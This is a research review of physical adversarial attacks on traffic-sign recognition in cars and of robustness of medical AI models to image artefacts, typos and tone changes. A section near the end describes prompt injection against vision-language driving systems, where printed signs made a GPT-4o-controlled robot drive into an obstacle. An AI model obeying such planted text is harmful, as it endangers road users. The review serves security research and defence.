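A shadow can make a classifier misread a traffic sign without leaving anything on it. In *Shadows Can Be Dangerous* (2022), Zhong, Liu and colleagues searched for the shadow shapes and positions that would do this. In image files, the shadows caused errors on 98.2% of test signs from the US LISA collection and 90.5% of those from the German collection. When a moving camera filmed real signs, the shadows caused errors more than 95% of the time. The attack needed no access to the model's parameters.

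In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2021) used a projector to cast computed patterns onto stop signs. They tested the attack on classifiers and detectors and reported success rates of up to 99% across a range of distances and angles. These results apply to dim conditions, since daylight washes out a projected image.

An infrared laser can change how a sign looks to a camera without passers-by noticing, because people can't see infrared light. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Reflections*, aimed such lasers at signs and tested two recognition systems with four infrared-sensitive cameras. The reflections caused misreadings in up to 100% of attempts indoors with everything stationary, and in at least 80.5% outdoors with a moving vehicle. The attack works only if the camera's sensor registers infrared light, so a good infrared filter should stop it.

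An attacker using light has to bring equipment to the site and keep it aimed at the sign. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, regard the cost of that equipment and the need for suitable lighting as the main obstacles to widespread use of such attacks. They return to printed patterns and try to make them harder to spot.

### Edge patches and ready-made stickers

Ji and colleagues argue that most sticker attacks cover the part of a sign that drivers look at, such as the number or the arrow. Their attack changes only a narrow ring along the sign's edge, on average less than 10% of the pixels. An image generator produces the pattern, and the search penalises differences from the sign's colour or texture.

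They tested it on four classifiers trained on Chinese traffic signs, using 265 pictures. The best success rates ranged from 80% to 92% across the classifiers. These figures are for white-box attacks on image files, so they aren't comparable to the drive-by results above. For the physical test, the team printed altered signs on A4 paper, photographed them with a phone from various distances and angles, and cropped the photographs before classifying them. They report that the attack still worked. But using cropped photographs of paper signs skips the same steps that Lu and colleagues, in 2017, criticized other tests for skipping. A thin ring on a full-size sign would also be among the first details to blur at a distance.

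*Adversarial Sticker* (2021) used ready-made stickers and searched only for the best position and angle on the sign. It attacked a version of YOLO trained on Chinese road signs, which could therefore confuse one sign with another. Stickers added to image files cut the detector's mean average precision (a standard score between 0 and 1) from 0.82 to 0.23. In some photographs of real stickers, the detector read a speed limit of 100 as 40 or 30.

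### Signs that an image generator draws

The pattern for an appearing attack could be on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van, so nobody has to touch a sign. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called DiffSign. It uses Stable Diffusion, a model that draws pictures from written descriptions, to make patterns that resemble logos or street art.

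Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. DiffSign keeps the generator's parameters fixed and adjusts the starting noise and one of the text inputs that guide the process. In each round, the attacker measures how confidently the detector YOLO v5 reports the desired sign in the finished picture, and uses the gradient to raise that confidence. Another part of the loss steers the picture away from features that people would recognise, such as the word "STOP". Because the generator has learned to draw coherent pictures, the result looks less like noise than a pattern computed pixel by pixel does.

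The team printed the pictures as posters 60 cm square and filmed them outdoors from various angles and from up to 30 metres away. The table shows the share of frames in which YOLO v5 reported the false sign.

| False sign | Sunny | Cloudy | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
| Speed limit 5 km/h | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

The stop-sign poster also worked on detectors that were not used in the search. With the camera facing the poster on a sunny day, its success rate averaged 64% on YOLO v4, 81% on YOLO v11 and 100% on Faster R-CNN. The team also digitally pasted the pictures into 1,000 scenes, and the results suggest that DiffSign works across different detectors better than older methods do. DiffSign averaged 82.7% across eight detectors. The pattern from Zhao and colleagues reached 98.6% on YOLO v3, the model used to compute it, but no more than 20.4% on any of the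 other seven.

Even so, success rates can vary widely between tests. DETR, a transformer-based detector, reported a stop sign in 99% of the outdoor frames but only 42% of the pasted scenes. The pasted pictures were often small and sometimes rotated, which may explain part of the difference.

The share of frames also gives little information about when the detector makes its mistake, which matters because a car needs time to react. Ma and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each pattern. The simulated car made an unnecessary stop in every run with DiffSign and in none with the older patterns. The detector recognised the older patterns only at close range, too late to affect the car's decision.

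## Tests of sign recognition in cars on sale

The road experiments used models that researchers had downloaded or trained themselves. Far fewer studies have tested the sign recognition in cars on sale. Manufacturers keep their models secret, and a model's output passes through several more steps before it reaches the driver.

### From the camera to the driver

In a commercial system, a camera, usually behind the windscreen, films the road and a neural network searches each frame for signs. The car takes several seconds to reach a sign, so the network has dozens of frames in which to detect it. Developers can program other software to require several detections before the car reacts, which suppresses false alarms, and to keep a sign in memory for some time after it leaves the camera's view. Many cars also store speed limits in a digital map, so the software needs a rule for when the map and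 the camera give different limits.

Cars also differ in what they do with the result. Some only show the sign on the dashboard, and some let the driver set the cruise control to the limit shown. Others warn a driver who exceeds the limit, a kind of speed assistance that EU rules now require in new cars. The same misreading could therefore be more dangerous in some cars than in others.

An outside tester sees only the final output of this chain. If a car displays the right speed limit despite stickers on the sign, the network may have recognised the sign anyway or detected it once from far away, or the car may have taken the limit from its map. The tester also has no access to the model's gradients, so these tests use transfer attacks or changes made by hand.

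### Early tests on single systems

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the car-security unit of Harman International, an electronics company, reported in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) what they believed was the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial system. They altered only speed limit signs, because most commercial systems of the time recognised no others, and used grey patterns that could pass for wear or sun damage.

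The researchers computed the patterns on their own classifiers and expected fewer than 5% to transfer to the car. Printing hundreds of full-size signs was impractical, and they couldn't test signs on a parked car because its system worked only while the car was moving. So they displayed about 1,500 altered signs on a television, photographed the screen from various angles at 7 to 15 metres, and ran a different classifier on the photographs. They kept about 100 signs that fooled this classifier in more than 90% of the views in which it had read the unaltered sign correctly, and chose by hand which of those to print.

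The team then drove the car around a test track in Israel's Negev desert for several laps, at 30 to 70 km/h, and recorded its readings from its internal data network. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs worked on almost every lap. Some made it report the wrong speed limit that the team had chosen. Others froze the recognition system for about a minute. The team hadn't expected this and couldn't explain it, but also counted it as a success. When the car didn't react to a sign at all, they counted a failure, reasoning that ignoring a tampered sign is a reasonable response.

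The 40% figure applies to signs that had already passed a demanding selection, so it greatly overstates how often an arbitrary pattern would transfer. But it is a fair estimate of what a patient attacker could have done to that car, which Morgulis and colleagues did not name, because an attacker with a television and a camera could make the same selection.

The security company McAfee published the best-known test in February 2020, after 18 months of work. Its team targeted a camera system made by Mobileye, whose products were in more than 40 million vehicles. They tested a Tesla Model S and a Model X from 2016, which had Tesla's first generation of driver-assistance hardware and Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip. They had started with stop signs in the laboratory but switched to speed-limit signs because cars at the time did not brake automatically for stop signs.

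The team designed stickers that made their own webcam-based classifier misread a 35 mph sign. A set of these stickers made the Tesla display a limit of 85 mph. The team then used fewer and fewer stickers to see when the attack would fail. It still worked with only one piece of black electrical tape, about two inches (5 cm) long, that extended the middle bar of the 3.

The tape is a borderline adversarial perturbation. Nobody computed its shape, and it lengthened the middle bar of the 3, which made the digit look somewhat more like an 8, so a hurried person might make the same mistake. The misreading is good evidence that the EyeQ3 was bad at reading a slightly damaged digit. The original stickers are better evidence than the tape that attacks developed on one model can transfer to a commercial one.

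McAfee also showed that the misreading could affect the car's speed. Tesla's cruise control could adopt the limit the camera had read, and when the driver double-tapped the control lever, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph. The driver braked well before it reached that speed. The 50 mph in the title of MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) is the difference between the two limits, but the car never gained that much speed. According to McAfee, the attack seemed to work only on the first version of this cruise control, and only when the driver double-tapped the lever.

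McAfee informed Tesla and Mobileye in the autumn of 2019. Both were interested and grateful, but neither announced any plan to fix the existing hardware. Mobileye said newer versions of its camera system handled these cases. McAfee could not fool Mobileye's latest camera in a 2020 vehicle, but described this testing as very limited. CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape* reported that Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016. The newest Teslas at the time didn't appear to recognise signs at all. The result therefore applies to hardware that new Teslas no longer had, although many older ones still did.

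Another Mobileye product, the 630 Pro, accepted a projected speed limit sign. In a demonstration described in Cyber@BGU's *Signs from above*, researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel used a drone to project the sign onto a building as a Renault Captur drove past. The speed limit displayed in the car changed from 30 to 90 km/h. The device only informs the driver, so the car's speed did not change. The projected sign was an ordinary, legible one and the camera read it correctly, but the system didn't check whether a sign on the wall of a building was real.

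### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four vehicle models from best-selling US brands, because a test on one system can't show whether other brands have the same weakness. They estimate that their sample covers at least 33.2% of the commercial sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. To protect the manufacturers, they listed five models, one of which they had not tested, and did not say which result belonged to which car.

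Wang and colleagues concentrated on hiding attacks and chose three that had already worked in the physical world on models not used to compute them. The first was the method of Eykholt and colleagues, the second was that of Zhao and colleagues, and the third came from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which had reported success against a commercial car. Wang and colleagues computed the patterns on two academic detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, for stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, and tested them outdoors on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful unless the car displayed the sign correctly. A car that displayed nothing therefore counted as fooled, whereas Morgulis and colleagues would have counted that as a failed attack.

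Of the 30 combinations of attack, academic detector, car and sign, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Yet some attacks worked every time against one car's recognition of one kind of sign. Two complete successes and 28 complete failures would give the overall rate, so it doesn't mean that every car had a one-in-fifteen chance of being fooled. Wang and colleagues point out that the vulnerable function, in a car from a leading brand, was much easier to attack than the academic models.

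The 28 failures show that published patterns, unmodified, mostly don't work on these cars. They are weaker evidence that the cars are secure, because nobody adapted the patterns to the cars. An attacker who owned one of the cars could test many candidates, as Morgulis and colleagues did, and keep whichever worked. The tests also covered only two kinds of sign, in bright sunlight, and recorded only what appeared on the display, not whether a car would have missed a stop or hit anything.

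Wang and colleagues told the companies about the results. They probably had to keep the cars anonymous to publish, but owners of the vulnerable car model therefore can't find out that they have it, and other researchers can't check whether its manufacturer has fixed the problem.

### Spatial memorization

Wang and colleagues found an unexpected feature in the cars that may explain many of the failures. Once the system detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until the car has finished responding to it, for example by driving past that location. The team showed a car a stop sign for one second and then hid it, and the system still had the sign stored 60 seconds later. They call this feature spatial memorization and found it to be common in commercial systems.

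One good reason to build a car this way is that a stop sign still applies even if a lorry blocks the camera's view of it just when the car needs to act.

Memory makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. To hide a stop sign, the attacker must fool the detector at every moment of the approach, because a single detection puts the sign into memory. To make a false sign appear, the attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose the system has 20 independent chances to detect a sign, and one detection is enough. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment then succeeds overall with a probability of

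0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

That is about 12% of passes. Now take an appearing attack that works only 10% of the time at each moment. The probability that it fails at a given moment is 0.9, and it fails overall only if it fails at all 20, so its probability of success is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

The attack that is far weaker in any single frame succeeds about seven times as often.

This is a simplification. Neighbouring frames look alike, so a pattern that fools the detector at 12 metres will probably still fool it at 11.5. The more closely the results at different moments are linked, the closer the two attacks' overall rates are to their single-moment rates of 90% and 10%.

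The rule for storing a sign matters even more. The table compares a car that stores a sign after one detection with one that requires two in a row, again with 20 independent moments.

| Detections needed to store a sign | Hiding attack, 90% per moment | Appearing attack, 10% per moment |
|---|---|---|
| One | 12% | 88% |
| Two in a row | 84% | 16% |

A small change to this rule in the software reverses the result, making false signs much less likely to appear and real signs much easier to hide. A manufacturer therefore can't protect against both attacks by adjusting the rule alone. Testers also need to know the rule to calculate how a car will respond from single-frame results.

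The metrics that Wang and colleagues propose take account of this by using the shortest time, t, in which a system can store a sign. At speed v, the car covers a distance of v × t in that time, and they divide the approach into segments of this length. A hiding attack has to succeed in all of the segments, and an appearing attack in at least one. If pⱼ is the attack's chance of success in segment j, there are m segments, and the results are independent, these conditions become:

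hiding: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

appearing: 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₘ)

For example, suppose a sign is detectable from 30 metres, the car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and the system needs a tenth of a second to store a sign. The car covers 1.5 metres in that time, so the approach has 20 segments. A hiding attack that has a 90% chance of working in each segment has a 12% chance of working in all of them. At half the speed there are 40 segments and the chance falls to 1.5%, while at twice the speed there are 10 and it rises to 35%. On this model, signs are easier to hide from faster cars, which also have less time to correct a mistake.

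The usual academic measure, the share of frames in which an attack works, doesn't account for spatial memorization. Wang and colleagues give the example of an attack that always fails in the first half of the approach and always works in the second. It scores 50% whether it hides a real sign or makes a false one appear. In a car with spatial memorization, the hiding attack would never succeed, because the car would store the sign in the first half, while the appearing attack would succeed on every pass. This example doesn't assume that the segments are independent.

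They then used the new metric to recalculate the success rates of earlier attacks on academic detectors. Some white-box hiding attacks succeeded 6.6% of the time or less, compared with about 56% by the usual measure. The success rate of hiding attacks transferred between models could be as low as about 13%. One refinement to an attack added more than 20 percentage points to its success rate by the usual measure, but only about 1 point by the new metric. The usual measure could also make a hiding attack look easier than another attack from the same paper when it was much harder.

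Remembering signs helps a car only if it detects the sign at least once. Chen and colleagues' "person" poster was one of the most effective hiding attacks in the road experiments, and the detector recognised it as a stop sign in only one of 405 frames. If one frame were enough to store the sign, that attack would have failed. Their other two posters would still have succeeded, because the detector never recognised them as stop signs. The system that was fooled every time may also never have detected the sign.

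Spatial memorization may not be the main reason for the 28 failures. The patterns came from academic detectors, and such patterns often transfer poorly even to detectors without memory. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, Zhao's appearing pattern rarely worked on detectors other than the one used to compute it. A car's display doesn't show whether its network recognised nearly every frame or only one. Wang and colleagues describe memory only as one factor that might be important.

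### An appearing attack on two production cars

If a car's memory helps appearing attacks more than hiding attacks, appearing attacks should work better on real cars. The limited evidence so far is consistent with this. Ma and colleagues also tested DiffSign, their image-generator attack, on cars from two unnamed leading brands. They tried to make one car detect a 5 km/h speed limit and the other a "Children Crossing" warning.

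They placed the picture either directly in front of the car or off to the side, and drove past it ten times in each scenario on a sunny afternoon. A person in the back seat watched the displays, and an attack counted as a success if the false sign appeared. Between runs, the team moved the car away from the site and made sure its memory had cleared, so that a success could not carry over into the next run. The overall success rate was 97%, which probably means only one or two failures in a test of this size.

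This is a striking result for a black-box attack. The car displayed a limit of 5 km/h, which is implausible on most roads, so any map data it had did not override the camera. Comparing this result with Wang and colleagues' 6.67% is a poor test of whether memory is responsible, because the cars, signs and patterns were all different. DiffSign also transferred unusually well between academic detectors, which have no memory. A better test would be to try hiding and appearing attacks with similar single-frame success rates on the same car.

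Ma and colleagues also argue that memory would make their attack succeed every time at night, when the false stop sign appeared in fewer than half of the frames. That follows if one detection is enough to store a sign. But they drew this conclusion from recorded video, and their test of production cars was in daylight and included no stop sign. The unnecessary stops they reported happened in a simulator. On the real cars, they recorded only what appeared on the screen, so the 97% is a rate of false displays, not false braking.

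*Dynamic Deception* (2026) goes further in designing an attack around the whole system. The false sign is on the T-shirts of several pedestrians, who coordinate as they walk along the pavement so that the attack takes effect only when they act together. The pattern is a red camellia, chosen because its colour and general shape resemble a stop sign's, with a perturbation hidden in the flower. The attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model and relies on it transferring to the target model. The tests took place in CARLA, a driving simulator, so they are evidence of how such an attack could work but not of how any car on sale would respond.

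### Driving systems that read text

A conventional sign detector recognises only a fixed list of signs. Some researchers are now building driving systems on vision-language models, which can read any text in view and choose what the vehicle should do. Such a model could understand a temporary notice that no detector has been trained to recognise, but it is also vulnerable to prompt injection, as the medical models were when researchers wrote false text on surgical video.

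*CHAI* (2025) tested printed text signs as an attack on a small robot car. A second vehicle blocked the robot's path, so the right command was to stop. The attacker put a sign on that vehicle or beside the route to make the model command the robot to proceed. An attempt succeeded only if the robot moved forward and collided, which is a stricter test than whether a dashboard shows the wrong icon. The paper reports that a single sign could reliably take control of the robot, and shows the attack working against OpenAI's GPT-4o in different lighting. However, the robot lacked a production car's separate collision-avoidance systems, which might brake even if the model's command was to proceed.

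In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), researchers gave a model six edited camera views of a real street and a user's instruction, and asked it for a driving plan. In one scene, the model mistook an advertisement for a direction and turned right. In another, it drove forward as the user had asked, despite a "Road Closed" sign. These are individual cases on edited images, so they don't show how often either error occurs.

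A developer can't simply train a car's model to ignore text in the street, as might be reasonable for text on a surgical video, because the car has to follow some written instructions. The model must identify which ones come from a road authority, but an attacker can print a notice in the same typeface.

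## Tests with accidental errors

Most flawed inputs to a deployed model are accidental. Patients move during scans, doctors mistype words, and dirt builds up on road signs and camera lenses. Random pixel noise did almost no harm in earlier attack experiments, but blurring a scan or covering half a sign changes the image much more, so researchers have tested natural corruption separately.

### Worst-case and probabilistic robustness

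A model is robust in the worst case on an input if no perturbation within the budget makes its answer wrong. A single harmful perturbation is enough to fail this test, however rare it is. Probabilistic robustness is the share of random perturbations that the model survives. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, define it in a formula that simplifies to

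R(x, γ) = E[ 1{f(x + δ) = y} ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ γ

Here f is the model, y is the correct label, and γ limits the size of the perturbation, as ε did before. The term 1{…} equals 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. E is the average over random draws of δ.

Suppose a model classifies 100 images correctly, and each image has 10,000 equally likely perturbations, 20 of which make the model misclassify it. An attacker who can search the perturbations will always find one of those 20, so worst-case accuracy is 0%. A random perturbation leaves the classification correct in 9,980 cases out of 10,000, so probabilistic robustness is 99.8%.

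The linear model in the first section is a more extreme case. The computed perturbation changed its label, but random changes of the same size would have had to move its score nearly 200 times as far as they typically did to change the label. The model's probabilistic robustness is therefore effectively 100%.

A model's probabilistic robustness score depends on how the tester draws the random perturbations. A model could withstand 99% of random speckles but only 40% of blurs, so the score means little without a description of the errors behind it. Because the score is an average, it also doesn't show how failures are spread across images. A score of 40% could mean that the model withstands 40% of the blurs on every image, or every blur on 40% of the images and none on the rest.

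### Blur and artefacts in medical images

Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao tested two convolutional networks on PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of bowel tissue in nine classes. PathMNIST is part of MedMNIST v2, a public collection of small medical images. ResNet-18, the smaller network, classified 90.7% of the unaltered test images correctly. The table shows probabilistic robustness under some of the corruptions.

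| Corruption | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40.2% | 40.7% |
| Higher brightness | 62.8% | 67.9% |
| Poor focus | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| Lower brightness | 76.8% | 77.0% |
| Changed colour saturation | 77.0% | 76.9% |

Random motion blur made both networks wrong more than half the time. ResNet-50 was more accurate than the other network on clean and out-of-focus images, but it had almost no advantage under motion blur.

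Zhang and colleagues argue that probabilistic robustness is a more practical measure for medicine than worst-case robustness, but their experiment doesn't compare the two because they ran no attacks on these networks. They don't state how strong the blurs were. The standard MedMNIST images are only 28 by 28 pixels, so a blur a few pixels wide can wipe out much of the tissue structure. The 40% is therefore good evidence that some natural corruption does serious damage, but a poor estimate of how often a model would fail in a pathology laboratory.

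Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, tested whether general assistants can work with flawed scans. They used 100 healthy and 100 diseased cases each of brain MRI, chest X-ray and OCT (cross-sectional scans of the retina). They added noise, motion, uneven brightness, cropping or rotation at two strengths. The weak versions left the images readable, but the strong ones made them useless for diagnosis, so the correct response to those was to report the poor quality.

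The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and MedGemma. Their average accuracy on the unaltered images was 60% to 65%, when guessing would give 50%. Weak artefacts lowered accuracy by 3.3% of its original value on MRI, 9.1% on OCT and 10.5% on X-rays. BiomedCLIP, a smaller model that matches medical images with text, had the largest drop, from 76.0% to 46.6% on chest X-rays with weak noise.

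Some artefacts improved results. For example, weak cropping raised the accuracy of one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on brain tumours by 13.3%, to 73.9%. An attacker trying to cause errors would have discarded that change, but accidental changes can make a model more or less accurate. Such gains and losses are also easier to produce when a model starts out not much better than guessing.

The models rarely flagged unusable images. On average they flagged 19.4% of the MRI scans with strong artefacts, 12.8% of the OCT scans and 11.5% of the X-rays. The answer format made a big difference. The later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 62.9% of MRI scans with strong noise when it could answer freely, but 5.1% when the prompt required a structured output. Hospital software would probably need structured answers, because other programs have to process them.

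Cheng and colleagues checked their results on retinal photographs with real artefacts. Most models again became less accurate. MedGemma lost 41% of its accuracy on the readable photographs with artefacts, mainly because it diagnosed disease in healthy eyes. But it also flagged 78% of the ungradable photographs, the highest rate of any model. The test is small, with 100 photographs in each of the two readable groups, but valuable because the artefacts weren't simulated.

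These models date from 2024 and 2025. *Perceive and Calibrate* includes a newer one, GPT-5-Mini, and simulates faults specific to each type of scanner. A CT scanner, for example, can take fewer views to save time or reduce radiation, which leaves stripes across the image. The table shows accuracy on questions with a fixed set of answers when either the image has stripes or the question has random typos.

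| Model | Unaltered | Stripes in the CT image | Typos in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 79.6% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 70.7% | 65.7% | 66.8% |
| InternVL-3-9B | 75.7% | 64.3% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.9% | 60.7% | 66.8% |
| Lingshu-7B | 78.6% | 77.1% | 69.3% |

All of these percentages are consistent with a test of 280 questions. If there were 280, GPT-5-Mini gave four fewer correct answers with the stripes and seven fewer with the typos, which is too few to show much of an effect. Scores fell more on open-ended questions, which were scored with ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words the model's answer shares with a reference answer. With stripes, GPT-5-Mini's score fell from 49.2 to 42.8. Lingshu, a medical model trained partly on the same data, fell from 75.1 to 59.8, although its accuracy on fixed-answer questions had barely changed. Some of that drop may be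 harmless, because different wording can lower ROUGE-1 even when the medical content is right.

### Typos and tone in clinical text

In *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text* (2021), Moradi, Blagec and Samwald tested three language models trained on hospital notes. They simulated seven kinds of error in characters and nine in words, including missing words, unexpanded abbreviations and wrong verb tenses. Where an edit could change the meaning, as when "developed hypotension" became "did not develop hypotension", they checked the examples by hand and corrected the label.

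Making at most one change per example lowered every model's scores. On the task of deciding whether one sentence about a patient follows from another, ClinicalBERT's accuracy fell from 82.4% to 76.8% when a word lost a random letter, and to 73.9% when a word had a common misspelling. These examples are a sentence or two long, far shorter than a discharge summary.

Patients now write directly to language models, and their messages vary in tone and formatting as well as spelling. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested four models, including GPT-4, on 61 questions from fictional cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit. They made nine altered versions of each message. Some had typos, had extra spaces or were written in all capitals, and others had a hesitant or dramatic tone. They then used a language model to record whether each answer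 advised the patient to manage the problem at home, visit a clinician, or get a test or referral.

A language model may change its advice when asked the same question again. Gourabathina and colleagues measured how often that happened and subtracted it from the rate of change for altered text. The table shows the increase caused by the alteration, in percentage points.

| Alteration | Manage at home | Visit a clinician | Test or referral |
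|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Hesitant tone | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Dramatic tone | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |

The study's main warning is that the alterations made the models recommend less care. Most of the alterations did, but the evidence for typos is mixed. Typos raised the rate of switches towards managing at home by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. Among the cases with a clinician's answer for comparison, mistaken switches in that direction rose by 1.8 points, which was significant. So typos made the advice less stable, but only weakly tended to shift it towards too little care.

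In a separate test on 1,333 exam-style cases, typos lowered the accuracy of the models' diagnoses by about 7 points. Capital letters, extra spaces and swapping the patient's gender each lowered it by 5 to 9 points, so it's hard to attribute the loss from typos to anything particular about spelling.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, collected 7,356 judgements from ten physicians and tested five models on changes of gender and tone, but not on typos. GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority view on 91.7% of the original decisions, slightly more than the individual physicians did (90.5%). A dramatic tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points.

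Rewriting a message might change its medical information, in which case a model would be right to change its advice. So the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where most physicians gave the same recommendation for both versions. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points on average, Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2, while the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8. The earlier *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) also found that gender and style affected models' treatment advice more than clinicians'.

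In the 2025 experiment, the altered messages mostly led to less care, but in *Sense and Sensitivity* they made the models more likely to recommend care that patients didn't need. The two studies used different models and judged answers differently, so their results don't contradict each other. They suggest that accidental changes in wording may not push all models in the same direction.

### Realistic typos and the size of the model

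When people mistype, they tend to hit neighbouring keys, and they make more mistakes in long words. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built a program that imitates these habits on the keyboards of 12 languages. It swaps two letters only if a touch typist would use different hands for them, and it leaves numbers unchanged. Human judges rated 10 of 15 English sentences with these typos as natural, compared with about 5 of 15 when the typos ignored the keyboard layout.

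Realistic typos did less damage than typos generated without regard to keyboard layout. When 40% of the words contained typos, a small Gemma model from Google scored 42.7 on school mathematics problems with the realistic typos and 26.0 with the others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training data of such models already contains typical human errors. Experiments with random typos may therefore overstate the harm from ordinary typing errors. This explanation would not apply to the ICD-coding network, which converted nearly every typo, random or chosen, to the same unknown word.

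They tested 18 open models and concluded that size does not guarantee robustness, but also reported that larger models lose less. Both statements can be true, and part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. The table shows how much the scores of the versions trained to follow instructions drop when 10% of the words contain typos, averaged over tasks and languages. The percentages are the published relative losses, and the losses in points are calculated from the published scores.

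| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 9.9% (2.4 points) | 5.7% (2.9 points) | 3.7% (2.3 points) |
| OLMo | 9.5% (1.7 points) | 7.9% (2.5 points) | 4.3% (1.7 points) |
| Qwen | 5.7% (1.7 points) | 8.2% (4.0 points) | 5.7% (2.9 points) |

Typos lower the scores of the larger Gemma and OLMo models by a clearly smaller percentage, but Qwen shows no such trend. The drop in points does not shrink steadily with size in any of the families. The smallest Gemma model falls from about 23.8 to 21.5 and the largest from about 61.4 to 59.1, a drop of about 2.3 points in both cases.

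Both measures are valid. A small model that already fails most questions has few correct answers to lose, so the loss in points makes it look more robust than it is. But a hospital that wants to know how many extra mistakes typos will cause needs the loss in points. The larger model still makes far fewer mistakes overall.

The largest model in this comparison has 13 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for the much larger systems in use in 2026. GPT-5-Mini's small losses in *Perceive and Calibrate* are encouraging, though OpenAI has not published its size. Training clearly matters too. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, MedGemma-27B lost 1.3 points on the cases where physicians didn't change their minds, while two models with 32 billion parameters lost ten times as much. Those tests changed tone and gender rather than adding accidental errors, but they show that parameter count is a poor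 predictor of a particular model's losses.

How much errors lower a model's score also depends on the task and the language. Zhao and colleagues found that models could usually still judge whether one sentence followed from another, but errors impaired their mathematical reasoning much more. With typos in 10% of the words, Qwen models lost 5.6% of their score in English and 17.5% in Bengali. A developer who tests only English messages could therefore miss most of the drop for patients who write in a language such as Bengali.

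### Damaged, dirty and badly lit road signs

For *Analysis of Market-Ready Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Cars* (2021), researchers at the University of Zagreb drove 17 cars from 14 brands past seven speed-limit and "no overtaking" signs on a campus road, in dry daytime weather. Each car made one pass with the signs unaltered and one for each of eight kinds of alteration, and a researcher noted what the car's display showed. Each row below covers 119 possible readings, except the row for half-covered signs, which combines three passes.

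| Condition of the signs | Correct | Misread | Not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 73% | 5% | 22% |
| Red border covered in black | 59% | 5% | 36% |
| Small changes to the symbol, first version | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| Small changes to the symbol, second version | 4% | 14% | 82% |
| Part of the symbol covered in white, or mirrored | 34% | 3% | 63% |
| Half of the sign covered | 2% or less | 2% or less | 98–100% |
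| Graffiti over the symbol | 0% | 2% or less | 98–100% |

Even with new, clean signs, the cars displayed the wrong sign 5% of the time. In one error, a car displayed a 90 km/h limit as 30 km/h. The 22% figure for unrecognised signs overstates the cameras' weakness, because some cars display only speed limits.

The researchers placed these alterations by hand to imitate damage, rather than computing them. Some of the small changes, such as black paper that made a 60 look like an 80, were close to deliberate deception. Small changes caused the most misreadings, whereas heavy damage almost always left the display without a reading. A wrong limit may be worse than none for a driver who relies on the display, though for an automated car approaching a stop sign, a missing reading could be just as dangerous as a wrong one.

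Graffiti over the symbol stopped recognition far more reliably than the published attack patterns that Wang, Xie and colleagues tried on commercial cars. It isn't necessarily a better adversarial perturbation, because a person might not be able to read the covered symbol either, whereas the graffiti-shaped stickers in the road experiments left "STOP" legible. The Zagreb test included no human readers for comparison. Its signs were also new, so it provides no evidence about fading.

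Cars also make mistakes on ordinary roads where nobody has deliberately altered the signs. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, tested the speed-limit assistance in three cars in 2026. Auto Express reported that the worst, an MG ZS, displayed the right limit for 91.3% of the distance driven but at only 74.3% of the points where the limit changed. The best car scored 98% by distance and 90% at the changes, according to Bodyshop Magazine's *Thatcham Research calls for Intelligent Speed Assist rethink*. A car can score well by distance despite several mistakes at junctions if it drives a long stretch with one limit. Similarly, the share of frames in which an attack succeeds may not show whether it affects a whole drive.

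These figures cover the whole system, which may use satellite navigation and map data as well as a camera, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. The test measures how often drivers get wrong information. It doesn't show how often the camera misreads a sign, because an outdated map could cause the same error as a dirty sign.

Poor light can make a sign hard to read in an image before any model processes it. Kassing, Gibbons and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Sign Characteristics for Machine Vision Safety Benefits*, filmed road signs from a car in the eastern United States and rated how legible the characters were in the images. Legibility fell as daylight faded and was poor at night, partly because their cameras blurred the picture. Heavy traffic often hid roadside signs. They did not run recognition software and encountered too little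 bad weather to measure its effects.

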